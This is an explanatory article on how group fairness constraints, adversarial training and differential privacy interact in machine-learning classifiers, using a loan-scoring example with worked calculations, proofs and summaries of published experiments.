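# Adversarial robustness of fairness-constrained models, and whether defences can be combined with fairness and privacy training

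## Fairness constraints, gradient-based defences and private training

Developers try to build group fairness, adversarial robustness and differential privacy into machine-learning models that make decisions about people. A group-fair model meets some measurable standard of equal treatment across groups defined by a sensitive attribute, such as sex or race. An adversarially robust model stays accurate when someone tampers with its inputs or training data. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from the trained model about a single person in the training set. Each property has its own training methods, most of which researchers developed separately.

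A bank that scores loan applications has reason to want a model that is fair, robust and private. Anti-discrimination law covers credit, applicants gain from adjusting the figures they declare, and the training data contains former customers' financial records. It is less clear whether one model can have all three properties, because a defence against one risk often changes a model's exposure to others. *SoK*, a survey by Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), documents these side effects.

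Suppose the bank's classifier takes an application (income, debts, years in the current job) and outputs the probability that the applicant will repay. The bank approves applicants whose probability is at least one half. Ordinary, or *unconstrained*, training adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimise the average of a loss *L*, with no fairness, robustness or privacy term. The loss grows as the model assigns less probability to the actual outcome. The applicants fall into two *protected groups*, 0 and 1, according to their value of the sensitive attribute. The bank tests the model on 200 past borrowers whose outcomes are known.

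| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, model approves | 48 | 28 |
| Repaid, model refuses | 12 | 12 |
| Defaulted, model approves | 8 | 8 |
| Defaulted, model refuses | 32 | 52 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

### Comparing groups

Let $\hat Y=1$ denote an approval, $Y=1$ a borrower who repays, and $A$ the group. Each common fairness criterion requires some rate to be the same for both groups.

| Criterion | Rate that must match | Group 0 | Group 1 |
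|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | approvals, $\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid A=a)$ | 56% | 36% |
| Equal opportunity | true positives, $\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,A=a)$ | 80% | 70% |
| Equalised odds | true positives, and also false positives, $\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid Y=0,A=a)$ | 80% and 20% | 70% and 13% |
| Accuracy parity | errors, $\Pr(\hat Y\neq Y\mid A=a)$ | 20% | 20% |

The same model satisfies accuracy parity exactly but fails three other tests. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) calls accuracy parity "equality of accuracy". A reliable borrower still has a 30% chance of refusal in group 1, compared with 20% in group 0.

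*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equal opportunity and equalised odds, and called demographic parity "seriously flawed" for two reasons. A bank can satisfy demographic parity by approving good borrowers in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages match. Demographic parity can also rule out a perfect model. In the example, a classifier that never erred would approve 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, and this 20-point gap is as large as the imperfect model's. Equalised odds always permits the perfect model. However, all of these criteria use only the counts, and the paper proves that quite different causal stories, which people might judge differently, can produce identical counts.

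Satisfying one criterion does not settle another. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, split the demographic-parity gap into three parts. With $\pi_a$ for the share of group *a* that repays, and TPR and FPR for the true-positive and false-positive rates,

$$\text{gap}=\pi_0(\text{TPR}_0-\text{TPR}_1)+(1-\pi_0)(\text{FPR}_0-\text{FPR}_1)+(\pi_0-\pi_1)(\text{TPR}_1-\text{FPR}_1).$$

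For the bank this gives 6.0 + 2.7 + 11.3 = 20 points, so more than half of the gap comes from the difference in repayment rates. Because the terms can offset one another, closing the demographic parity gap need not close the equal-opportunity gap. Suppose the bank changes the model to approve 46 people in each group. In group 0, 42 of them repay and 4 default; in group 1, 34 repay and 12 default. Demographic parity now holds exactly, but reliable borrowers get a loan 70% of the time in group 0 and 85% of the time in group 1, so the disadvantage has moved from group 1 to group 0. Rivas and Frank proved that perfect demographic parity is compatible with any equal-opportunity gap from −100 to +100 points.

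### Enforcing a criterion

*Fairness-constrained training* minimises error while it holds a group gap below a limit or charges the model for it. Let $q(\theta)$ be the difference between the two groups' average predicted probabilities. A constraint and a penalty on it look like this:

$$\min_\theta L(\theta)\ \text{ subject to }\ q(\theta)^2\le\tau,\qquad\qquad \min_\theta\, L(\theta)+\lambda\,q(\theta)^2 .$$

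With the constraint, the developer chooses the largest permitted gap. For instance, τ = 0.015 lets the averages differ by up to √0.015, or about 12 percentage points. In the version that Rivas and Frank use, a multiplier controls how strongly the constraint is enforced. After each pass through the data, the training procedure raises the multiplier if the gap exceeds the limit and lowers it if the gap is below the limit. With the penalty, the developer fixes the weight λ and learns the resulting gap only after training.

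Both forms act on probabilities because an approval count changes in whole units and so has no useful gradient for training. However, a small gap in average probability can accompany a large gap in decisions. If a model gave everyone in group 0 a probability of 0.51 and everyone in group 1 a probability of 0.49, with approval at 0.5 or above, the average probabilities would differ by two percentage points and the approval rates by 100. Any result for a fairness-constrained model therefore needs to include the gap in actual decisions as well as the gap in probabilities that training controlled.

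Developers can also edit or reweight the data before training, so that an ordinary training run picks up less bias. After training, they can change how the bank uses the model's scores without changing the model itself. Hardt and colleagues did this by choosing a separate threshold for each group. The bank could lower the threshold for group 1 until the model approves 32 of the group's 40 reliable borrowers, which matches group 0's 80%, but it would also approve any defaulters who score between the new and old thresholds. Equalised odds is harder to reach this way and may require the bank to randomise some decisions. In both cases the bank must use the applicant's group when it decides, whereas a constraint during training requires group information only for the training data.

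### Attacks and adversarial training

In an *evasion attack*, the attacker makes a small change to an input to flip a trained model's prediction, as when an applicant moves some debt off the form. In a *poisoning attack*, the attacker adds or alters training records to damage the resulting model. Some poisoning lowers accuracy in general, while a backdoor teaches the model to link a trigger pattern to a wrong label, so that it behaves normally except on inputs containing that pattern. The poison ratio is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones, so 50 poisoned records and 1,000 clean ones give a ratio of 5%.

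The standard evasion attack is *projected gradient descent* (PGD). It starts from the real input $x$ with true label $y$, or from a random point close by, and repeats the step

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\!\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which changing each feature increases the loss. The attack moves every feature by α in that direction. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then limits each feature's total change from its original value to at most the perturbation radius ε.

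In a toy version of the bank's model, the score is income minus 1.5 times debt, both in standardised units, and the model approves any applicant who scores above zero. A borrower who will default has income 0.2 and debt 0.4, so the score is −0.4 and the model refuses the loan. With ε = 0.3 and α = 0.1, each PGD step adds 0.1 to income and subtracts 0.1 from debt, which raises the score by 0.25. After two steps the score is +0.10 and the model approves the loan. After three it is +0.35 and both features have moved by the maximum of 0.3, so the projection undoes any further step. The best direction stays the same throughout in this linear model, but it changes in a neural network, which is why PGD recomputes the gradient at every step.

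*Adversarial training* turns the attack into a defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation finds the perturbation δ that increases the loss most while changing no feature by more than ε. The outer minimisation trains the model as usual on the perturbed inputs. In practice, the developer approximates the inner maximisation by running PGD on each batch against the current model.

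Researchers usually measure robustness by *robust accuracy*, a model's accuracy on inputs perturbed by a specified attack of specified strength. Mądry and colleagues reported more than 89% on handwritten digits (MNIST) and 46% on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) against their strongest attacks. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and it kept reaching nearly the same loss. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, still consider robustness to small bounded perturbations largely unsolved.

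The conjecture is about attackers who have a usable gradient, but a model can lack one without being any safer, a problem called *gradient masking*. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six completely and one partly. PGD-based adversarial training held up in their tests, but its variants can still mask gradients. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained a popular variant twice, changing only the random seed. One model scored 28.7% under PGD and the other 24.4%. Under a stronger set of attacks, the first fell to 10.4% and the second to 20.3%.

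That battery is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It combines two self-tuning forms of PGD with two other attacks, one of which uses no gradients, and records the worst result for each input. Two-class models like the bank's need particular care. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that some networks trained on voting data made such confident predictions that numerical rounding reduced the gradient to exactly zero. Without a gradient to follow, PGD fails, and the model scores as robust even if it isn't.

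Despite its name, *adversarial debiasing* is a fairness method, not a defence against attack. It trains a second network to predict the protected attribute from the main model's output, while the main model learns to predict repayment in a way that makes the second network fail. The second network is called the "adversary", but it never perturbs an input.

"Fairness" often refers to output classes rather than protected groups. Rivas and Frank point out that work on fair adversarial training for images usually equalises accuracy across classes such as cats and trucks. The bank's output classes are "repays" and "defaults". Its model is right about 76 of the 100 people who repaid and 84 of the 100 who defaulted, an 8-point gap between classes, although the two protected groups have identical error rates. A method that removed the class gap could leave the group gaps unchanged or widen them.

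### Private training

*Differential privacy* is a guarantee about the training procedure, which must involve some randomness. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use the following definition. Take two datasets *d* and *d′* that differ only in that one contains a certain person's record and the other does not. A training procedure *M* is $(\varepsilon_{priv},\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible trained models,

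$$\Pr[M(d)\in S]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon_{priv}}\,\Pr[M(d')\in S]+\delta .$$

The privacy budget $\varepsilon_{priv}$ limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome. At 0.1, including a customer's record can make an outcome at most about 11% more likely. At 1, it can make the outcome up to 2.7 times as likely, and at 8, nearly 3,000 times. The term δ allows a small probability that this limit fails, preferably less than one divided by the number of records. Papers often use ε without a subscript for the privacy budget, the perturbation radius and the poison ratio, which are unrelated.

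The usual way to get the guarantee for a neural network is *DP-SGD*, a noisy form of gradient descent. At each step it draws a random batch of expected size *B*, computes the gradient $g_i$ of the loss for every person in the batch separately, and updates the parameters by

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_i \frac{g_i}{\max(1,\lVert g_i\rVert_2/C)}+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\right),$$

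where η is the learning rate, *C* the clipping threshold and σ the noise level.

Suppose the model has two parameters, *C* = 1, σ = 1, and the batch holds three borrowers with gradients (3, 4), (0.6, 0) and (0, −0.5). The first has length 5, so *clipping* shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). The other two are shorter than 1 and don't change. The *sum* is (1.2, 0.3); without clipping it would have been (3.6, 3.5), nearly all of it due to one borrower. The algorithm then *adds noise*, a random draw with standard deviation 1 in each coordinate. If the draw is (−0.4, 0.7), the result is (0.8, 1.0), which the algorithm divides by three before stepping in the opposite direction. No borrower can move the sum by more than *C*, and the noise is in proportion to *C*, so an observer cannot tell with confidence whether a given borrower was in the batch. The noise here is about as large as the sum, but it matters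 much less in a batch of thousands because the algorithm adds it once per batch rather than once per borrower.

Every training step uses up some privacy, and an accounting method adds up the total. In one setting from Abadi and colleagues, each batch holds 1% of the data, σ is 4, δ is 0.00001 and training runs for 10,000 steps. The best earlier accounting method gave an $\varepsilon_{priv}$ of 9.34 for this run, while theirs gave 1.26. A privacy budget is thus an upper bound, and part of the difference between two papers' budgets may come from their accounting methods. Private training also lowers accuracy, by an amount that depends heavily on the clipping threshold, the noise level and the batch size, according to the survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025).

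### When a combination counts as effective

A parity constraint, adversarial training and DP-SGD all act on the same parameter updates during training. Combining them in code is fairly easy, but determining whether each remains effective is harder and requires a standard to judge it by.

Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, measure each method alone and call a combination *effective* if every method in it still delivers roughly what it delivered alone. One of their test cases is a network that judges from a photograph whether a person is under 30, with sex as the protected attribute. With no defence, it had an accuracy of 80.3%, a robust accuracy of zero and an equalised-odds gap of 28.1 points. Adversarial training alone raised robust accuracy to 37.4%, with an ordinary accuracy of 73.4%. A fairness penalty alone cut the gap to 10.9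 points, with an accuracy of 76.9%. DP-SGD alone gave a privacy budget of 2.89, with an accuracy of 74.1%. An effective combination has to roughly match these figures for the methods it includes. If a model trained with both adversarial training and the fairness penalty had a robust accuracy of 20%, it would be far more robust than the undefended model, but the methods would be in conflict under this standard because adversarial training alone reached 37.4%.

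Whether these defences can be combined also depends on the fairness metric, the attack and its strength, and the privacy budget. A combination may preserve demographic parity but lose equal opportunity, or withstand PGD at one radius but fail under AutoAttack or at a larger radius.

Combinations of methods must also be judged on accuracy. If a bank refuses every applicant, its rule satisfies demographic parity and equalised odds, no perturbation of an application can change the decision, and the rule leaks nothing because it was made without any data. But the decision is wrong for half of the 200 borrowers. Duddu and colleagues call a combination *viable* if it is effective and loses little accuracy compared with the least accurate of its methods used alone.

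## Why a fairness constraint can make a model easier to fool

A fairness constraint can change how many perturbed inputs fool a model, even though it doesn't refer to those inputs. To satisfy the constraint, training usually has to move the *decision boundary*, where the model switches from one prediction to another. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022) argued in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* that this tends to bring the boundary closer to people's data, so a smaller change to the data is enough to change the prediction. They proved the effect for a simple statistical model, found the same pattern in image classifiers, and described a "dichotomy" between fairness and robustness. The conference version, *On the Effects of Fairness to Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024), has the same theory and calls the trade-off "inherent".

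### Natural error and boundary error

A model that is wrong about a perturbed input may have been wrong about the original too. The error rate under attack, or *robust error*, is therefore the sum of two parts:

$$\underbrace{\Pr\big(f(X)\neq Y\big)}_{\text{natural error}}+\underbrace{\Pr\big(f(X)=Y\ \text{but}\ f(X+\delta)\neq Y\ \text{for some}\ \lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon\big)}_{\text{boundary error}} .$$

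Natural error is the ordinary error rate. Boundary error is the share of people the model classifies correctly until someone perturbs their input. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) traces this distinction to Zhang and colleagues, who based the training method TRADES on it.

The toy bank model scores applicants as income minus 1.5 times debt, so an attacker who can move each feature by up to ε can change the score by at most 2.5ε. The defaulter with a score of −0.4 is therefore 0.4/2.5 = 0.16 from the boundary. The model correctly refuses this person, but if ε is 0.3 an attacker can reverse the decision, so the person adds to boundary error. If ε is 0.1 the attacker can't reach the boundary, and the person adds to neither kind of error.

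A fairness constraint often reduces ordinary accuracy somewhat, which by itself raises robust error. The constraint makes the model easier to fool only if boundary error also rises.

### Three thresholds

Tran and colleagues analyse a model with one feature *X* and two equally common classes. In class −1, *X* follows a normal distribution with mean $m_-$ and standard deviation 1. In class +1, the mean $m_+$ is higher and the standard deviation *K* is greater than 1. The model predicts +1 whenever *X* exceeds a threshold *t*. Each class is also a protected group, so accuracy parity means equal error rates in the two classes.

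The *fair* threshold gives both classes the same error rate:

$$t_{fair}=\frac{K m_-+m_+}{K+1}.$$

The *natural* threshold minimises natural error. It lies where the two bell curves cross, because on either side of that point the model would do better to predict the other class:

$$t_{nat}=\frac{K^2m_--m_++K\sqrt{(m_+-m_-)^2+2(K^2-1)\ln K}}{K^2-1}.$$

The *robust* threshold $t_{rob}$ minimises robust error. An attacker pushes members of class −1 up by ε and members of class +1 down by ε. This causes the same errors as moving each class mean towards the other by ε, so we get $t_{rob}$ by replacing $m_-$ with $m_-+\varepsilon$ and $m_+$ with $m_+-\varepsilon$ in the formula for $t_{nat}$.

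The main theorem shows that the thresholds satisfy $t_{fair}<t_{nat}<t_{rob}$ if ε is less than half the distance between the means and *K* is not too large. The fair and robust thresholds therefore lie on opposite sides of the natural one, and the robust threshold moves further from it as ε grows.

With means of −1 and +1, standard deviations of 1 and 2, and ε = 0.2, the error rates match when the threshold is the same number of standard deviations from each mean. This gives *t* + 1 = (1 − *t*)/2, so the fair threshold is −1/3. The density curves cross where 3*t*² + 10*t* + 3 = 8 ln 2, so the natural threshold is about 0.24. Moving each mean toward the other by ε, to −0.8 and +0.8, changes the equation to 3*t*² + 8*t* + 1.92 = 8 ln 2, so the robust threshold is about 0.39.

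The errors follow from Φ, the cumulative normal distribution. At the fair threshold each class has an error rate of Φ(−0.667), or 25.2%. Under attack, the model gets a member of class −1 wrong if *X* is above −0.533, which is true of 32.0% of the class. It gets a member of class +1 wrong if *X* is below −0.133, which is true of 28.5%. The average is 30.3%. The same steps for the other two thresholds give the following, with small differences due to rounding:

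| Threshold | Error, class −1 | Error, class +1 | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair (−0.33) | 25.2% | 25.2% | 25.2% | 5.0% | 30.3% |
| Natural (0.24) | 10.8% | 35.2% | 23.0% | 4.0% | 27.0% |
| Robust (0.39) | 8.2% | 38.1% | 23.1% | 3.7% | 26.8% |

Accuracy parity raises robust error by 3.3 points compared with the natural threshold. About 2.3 points come from mistakes the model makes without an attacker, and only 1.1 are boundary error. Parity also no longer holds under attack, where the two classes' error rates are 3.5 points apart. The robust threshold widens the gap between the classes. This is a small example of the unequal effects of adversarial training, which *DAFA* (2024) attributes to how close together the classes lie.

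### Why equal errors bring the boundary closer

At the natural threshold, class +1 has more than three times the error rate of class −1 because its members are more spread out. The only way to equalise the rates is to lower the threshold. This corrects some errors in class +1, but it moves the boundary towards the closely packed members of class −1. The further the boundary moves, the more of them an attacker can push across it.

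When the radius ε is small, boundary error is roughly ε times the density of people at the threshold. The density is 0.185 at the natural threshold and 0.240 at the fair one, which gives estimated boundary errors of 3.7% and 4.8%, close to the exact figures. A fairness constraint therefore makes this kind of model easier to fool when it moves the threshold to where the density is higher.

Tran and colleagues make the same point using the average distance between people and the boundary. They prove that the fair threshold has the smallest average distance of any threshold between the two means. In the example, the average is 1.45 for the fair threshold, 1.53 for the natural one and 1.57 for the robust one.

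If two equally large classes have the same error rate, the model misclassifies the same number of people in each. It therefore predicts +1 for exactly half of all people, so the fair threshold is the median of the pooled data. No other threshold has a smaller average distance to the data. The argument works for any pair of distributions, but it requires the groups to be the classes and the classes to be equally large.

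A weaker constraint has the same effect to a lesser degree. When the developer adds a fairness penalty with weight λ, increasing λ moves the threshold from its natural position towards the fair one and reduces the average distance. The threshold reaches the fair position when λ is (*K* − 1)/(*K* + 1) in the paper's scaling, or one third in the example, and increasing λ further changes nothing.

### Experiments on images

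The experiments use three image datasets. UTKFace contains photographs of faces, which the networks classify by ethnicity (five categories) or age (nine bands). The same two attributes define the protected groups. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10 contains pictures of animals and vehicles. These two datasets have no protected groups in the ordinary sense, so the experiments use their output classes as groups.

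Training penalises the difference between each group's average loss and the overall average loss. The networks are a small convolutional network and two larger standard ones, ResNet-50 and VGG-13. The main attack is RFGSM, which takes a random step before following the gradient.

As the penalty weight rose, gaps between groups shrank, natural error grew and the average distance to the decision boundary fell sharply. On the UTKFace ethnicity task, networks trained with the penalty had boundary errors up to 9% larger than networks trained without it. The same trend held for other architectures and for a different kind of fairness training that minimises the loss of the worst-off group.

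The distance measurements are weaker evidence than the attacks. Exact distance is hard to compute in a deep network, so Tran and colleagues used the gap between the two highest output probabilities instead. That is a measure of confidence. Sharma, Gee and colleagues (2020), in *FaiR-N*, a method for training fair and robust networks on tabular data, give a better approximation for two outputs $f_0$ and $f_1$:

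$$d(x)\approx\frac{|f_0(x)-f_1(x)|}{\lVert\nabla_x f_0(x)-\nabla_x f_1(x)\rVert_2}.$$

A probability gap of 0.4 corresponds to a distance of 0.4 if the denominator is 1, but only 0.1 if it is 4. A fairness penalty that only made the network less confident would shrink the gap without moving the boundary.

Boundary error doesn't have this problem because it comes from actual attacks, though a test with AutoAttack would help to rule out gradient masking.

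### Training for both, and a bounded loss

If fairness weakens robustness, a developer might add adversarial training to compensate. Tran and colleagues tested this with an objective in three parts, which in outline is

$$\min_\theta\ \underbrace{L(\theta;D)}_{\text{real inputs}}+\underbrace{L(\theta;D^{adv})}_{\text{perturbed inputs}}+\lambda\sum_a\underbrace{\big|L(\theta;D_a)-L(\theta;D)\big|}_{\text{group gap}} .$$

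Here *D* is the training data, $D_a$ is the part that belongs to group *a*, and $D^{adv}$ is *D* after a PGD attack within a chosen training radius.

On the UTKFace ethnicity task, a larger training radius lowered robust error at every fairness weight tested, and a larger fairness weight reduced the gap between groups. However, natural error rose significantly with the training radius. The 2024 version concludes that including both terms "may not effectively reduce the trade-off" between accuracy, robustness and fairness. Even so, the experiment is hard to reconcile with a claim that adversarial training and a fairness penalty can't be combined at all, because adversarial training still lowered robust error with the penalty in place, and much of the harm was to accuracy. These trends alone can't settle whether the combination is effective.

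Tran and colleagues propose replacing the usual logarithmic loss with the *ramp loss*. The logarithmic loss is 0.69 when the model gives a person's true class a probability of 0.5, and 6.9 when that probability is 0.001. A few people far on the wrong side of the decision boundary can therefore dominate their group's average loss. The fairness penalty depends on that average, so it pushes the boundary further into the other group than equal error rates would require. The ramp loss stops growing at 1, which limits any one person's effect on the average.

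Fair networks had lower natural error and lower boundary error with the ramp loss than with the usual loss. The ramp loss also gave lower robust error than the uncapped logarithmic and exponential losses. But capping the loss can only remove the overshoot. In the two-class example, the fair threshold of −0.33 is already based on error counts, where every mistake counts equally, and its robust error is still 30.3%. No choice of loss can lower that error while the model has a single threshold and exact parity.

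### Where the direction can change

The proof only works if the protected attribute is the label. For a bank, one protected group would be everyone who repays and the other everyone who defaults. Real groups contain both kinds of borrower, so equal error rates no longer force the model to approve exactly half of the applicants, and the median argument fails.

Accuracy parity can then make a model harder to fool. Suppose a bank scores 100 borrowers from each of two groups, approves those above a threshold of 0, and faces an attacker who can move any score by 0.2. The model is wrong about 10 people in group 0 and 16 in group 1. The people who matter are these:

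| Borrowers | Score | Decision at threshold 0 | Decision at threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 defaulters, either group | −0.1 | refused, correctly | refused, correctly |
| 4 who repay, group 0 | 0.05 | approved, correctly | refused, wrongly |
| 2 defaulters, group 1 | 0.5 | approved, wrongly | refused, correctly |

Everyone else scores below −1 or above 2, so the choice between the two thresholds makes no difference to them. Raising the threshold to 1 adds four errors in group 0 and removes two in group 1, which leaves 14 in each. Natural errors therefore rise from 26 to 28. Under attack, the threshold at 0 produces 50 errors, because the attacker can flip the classifications of 24 people whom the model had classified correctly. The threshold at 1 still produces 28, because the constraint has moved the boundary away from those people's scores and nobody is close enough to it for the attacker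 to flip their classification.

Group sizes matter even when the groups are the classes. The theorem assumes that the two classes are equally common. If class −1 made up only a third of the population in the worked example, the natural threshold would already be −0.33, and accuracy parity would reduce neither accuracy nor robustness.

Other fairness criteria need their own analysis. Equal opportunity and equalised odds cannot be applied to the two-class model, because class −1 contains nobody with a positive label and so has no true-positive rate. Demographic parity can be applied, and it reverses the result for boundary error. A threshold of −3 satisfies it by giving a positive prediction to 97.7% of each class. Hardly anyone is near that boundary, so boundary error falls from 4.0% to 0.7%, but natural error rises to 50%, which makes the model useless. More generally, a constraint that pushes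 a model towards giving everyone the same prediction tends to raise natural error and lower boundary error.

Using a single feature is also restrictive, because the model can only move one threshold up or down. Tran and colleagues extend the analysis to more dimensions, but still assume that each class has a bell-shaped distribution. A model of real applicants might meet a constraint by relying less on one feature and more on another, and the theory doesn't determine whether the new boundary would pass through a denser or a sparser part of the data.

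Even an exact average distance to the decision boundary can also be misleading. If four people are at distances of 0.1, 0.1, 5 and 5, the average is 2.55, and an attacker with a radius of 0.2 can change the model's decision for two of them. If all four were at a distance of 1, the average would be lower, but the attacker couldn't change any of the decisions.

### Tests with protected groups

Surveys now list the effect as a known interaction. Duddu and colleagues write in their survey that group-fair models are easier to evade, and Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, repeats the argument about distance to the decision boundary. Both cite Tran and colleagues for that argument and neither adds a new experiment, so they do not replicate the result. Cresswell chose to collect negative interactions and notes that positive ones exist.

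Results on tabular data, with protected groups separate from the labels, are more mixed. Sharma and colleagues built distance into the training objective. One term penalises the difference between groups in how far refused applicants are from the boundary, which measures how much an applicant would have to change to be approved. Another term rewards a larger average distance for everyone. They compared the resulting networks with ordinary ones on income, credit and medical data, with sex, age and race respectively as the protected attribute, and averaged five runs:

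| Dataset | Accuracy | Average distance | Gap in true-positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 82.1% → 80.8% | 2.16 → 2.52 | 39.9 → 5.0 points |
| German Credit | 76.7% → 75.0% | 1.43 → 1.90 | 12.0 → 5.3 points |
| MEPS (medical) | 84.8% → 83.8% | 2.24 → 3.25 | 10.4 → 3.5 points |

On all three datasets, the groups came closer together and the average distance grew, while accuracy fell by one or two points. Fairness and robustness improved together, so more fairness does not always mean less robustness.

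The same experiments support part of Tran and colleagues' explanation. On the income data, Sharma and colleagues found that the fairness term by itself moved the boundary towards refused members of the disadvantaged group and made the model less robust. The distance term was needed to move the boundary back, but giving that term too much weight undid some of the fairness.

Their evidence on robustness is weaker than the table suggests. The distance in the table is the gap between the network's two raw outputs before they become probabilities. Doubling every raw output would double this distance without changing any decision or helping against any attack. Without a PGD test, the figures don't show that the models had become harder to fool.

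Rivas and Frank ran the PGD attack on the income data. Adding a demographic-parity constraint to adversarial training lowered accuracy, but the share of correct predictions that the attack could overturn fell from 2.37% to 1.94% in a logistic regression and from 3.30% to 3.03% in a small neural network. The second difference is well within the variation between their three runs. The constraint did not make these models noticeably easier to fool, which is consistent with the two-class example. However, the models with and without the constraint were both adversarially trained, so the comparison can't show how a parity constraint affects a model with no other defence.

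Another line of work finds that fairness and robustness support each other, but it measures a different kind of robustness, namely whether the gap between groups stays small when someone perturbs the inputs. Chai and Wang (2023), in *To Be Robust and to Be Fair*, studied attacks meant to widen this gap. They proved that if such attacks have little effect on the scores of correctly approved people in the disadvantaged group, then attacks on accuracy have little effect on similar people in the advantaged group. The guarantee weakens as the two sets of people become less alike, and it requires a model whose output changes smoothly with its input. Chai, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy*, also report that making fairness robust to attack improves the robustness of accuracy, and vice versa.

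These results are compatible with those of Tran and colleagues, who studied models that are fair on unperturbed inputs. The fair threshold in the worked example is such a model, and it loses its parity as soon as the attack begins. Chai and Wang's theorem gives no assurance to a bank that enforces parity only on real applications, because it assumes a model whose scores already hold steady under attack.

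## How adversarial training affects accuracy across classes and groups

Adversarial training raises a model's average robust accuracy, but some classes gain far more than others, and the classes that gain least tend to lose the most accuracy on unperturbed inputs. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) called this the "robust fairness" problem. Most research on it compares output classes, and there is much less evidence on protected groups.

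### Gaps between image classes

Xu and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 twice, once with unconstrained training and once with adversarial training. They then ran PGD with a radius of 8/255, which lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps. These are the error rates for the two hardest and the two easiest classes:

| | Cat | Dog | Ship | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
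| Natural error, unconstrained | 11.3% | 10.0% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Natural error, adversarially trained | 34.8% | 26.9% | 6.4% | 6.1% |
| Robust error, unconstrained | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Robust error, adversarially trained | 82.7% | 66.4% | 40.8% | 34.3% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the natural error for cats by 23.5 percentage points and lowered their robust error by only 17.3. For cars, it raised natural error by 4.3 points and lowered robust error by 65.7. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so a shortage of cat images can't explain the difference. Xu and colleagues found similar gaps on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, and with a larger network, with TRADES, and with randomised smoothing, a defence that averages a model's predictions over noisy copies of the input.

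The attack succeeded on every image against the undefended network, so the row of 100s doesn't show that the classes were equally robust before adversarial training. A weaker attack might have found differences between them.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) reported gaps between classes at about the same time, and warned that average robustness can give a false sense of security because an attacker can target the weakest class. *GF-Score* (2026), which proposes a way to measure these gaps without running attacks, says the 2020 study found differences of more than 30 points between classes.

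### Why hard classes lose out

Xu and colleagues explained the gap with a model of two normally distributed classes, one compact and one spread out, which Tran and colleagues later used to study fairness constraints. When the attack pushes the classes together, the number of members near the boundary rises faster for the compact class than for the spread-out one. The best boundary therefore moves further into the spread-out class, which is already harder to classify.

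In the earlier worked example, moving from the natural to the robust threshold lowers the compact class's robust error from 15.0% to 11.6% and raises the other class's from 38.9% to 42.0%. Average natural error hardly changes, so adversarial training can widen the gap between classes without making the model much less accurate overall.

The theory only partly fits the CIFAR-10 results. It predicts that natural error will fall for the easy class, but natural error rose for all four classes in the table. In *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) identified a separate effect that can raise natural error in every class. They studied linear classifiers for two equally spread-out classes, one more common than the other.

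In one of their examples, each input has 52 features with a standard deviation of 1. Four strong features have a mean of +1 in the rarer class and −1 in the common class. The other 48 are weak, with means of +0.5 and −0.5. The common class is about 7.4 times as common, and the attacker can move every feature by 0.75. Without an attacker, the best classifier uses all 52 features and is wrong about fewer than 0.1% of either class. But a shift of 0.75 is enough to reverse a weak feature, so the best robust classifier ignores all 48 of them. Its natural error on the rarer class is

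$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln R}{2\sqrt m\,(\eta-\varepsilon)}-\sqrt m\,\eta\right),$$

where *R* is the ratio of the class sizes, *m* is the number of strong features and η is their mean. With *R* = 1, both classes would have an error of Φ(−2), or 2.3%, which is the cost of giving up the weak features. With *R* = 7.4, ln *R* is 2 and the rarer class has an error of Φ(0), or 50%, while the common class has almost none. The attacker leaves only 0.25 of each strong feature's mean, so the classifier has little evidence to go on and mostly predicts the common class. A bank faces this kind of imbalance if far more of its borrowers repay than default.

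This result depends on how the data are distributed. Hu and colleagues also analysed the Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values far more often than the normal distribution. In that case, if the imbalance is large enough, the best ordinary classifier and the best robust classifier both predict the common class for every input, so robustness does not widen the accuracy gap. If the class means are far enough apart, robustness narrows the gap.

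Their experiments followed both patterns. On handwritten digits with class imbalances of 2, 5 and 10 to 1, adversarial training widened the gap in natural accuracy, and widened it more as the imbalance grew. When a small network was trained to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, adversarial training added almost nothing to the gap at 5 and 10 to 1, because even without adversarial training the network misclassified nearly every image of the rarer class.

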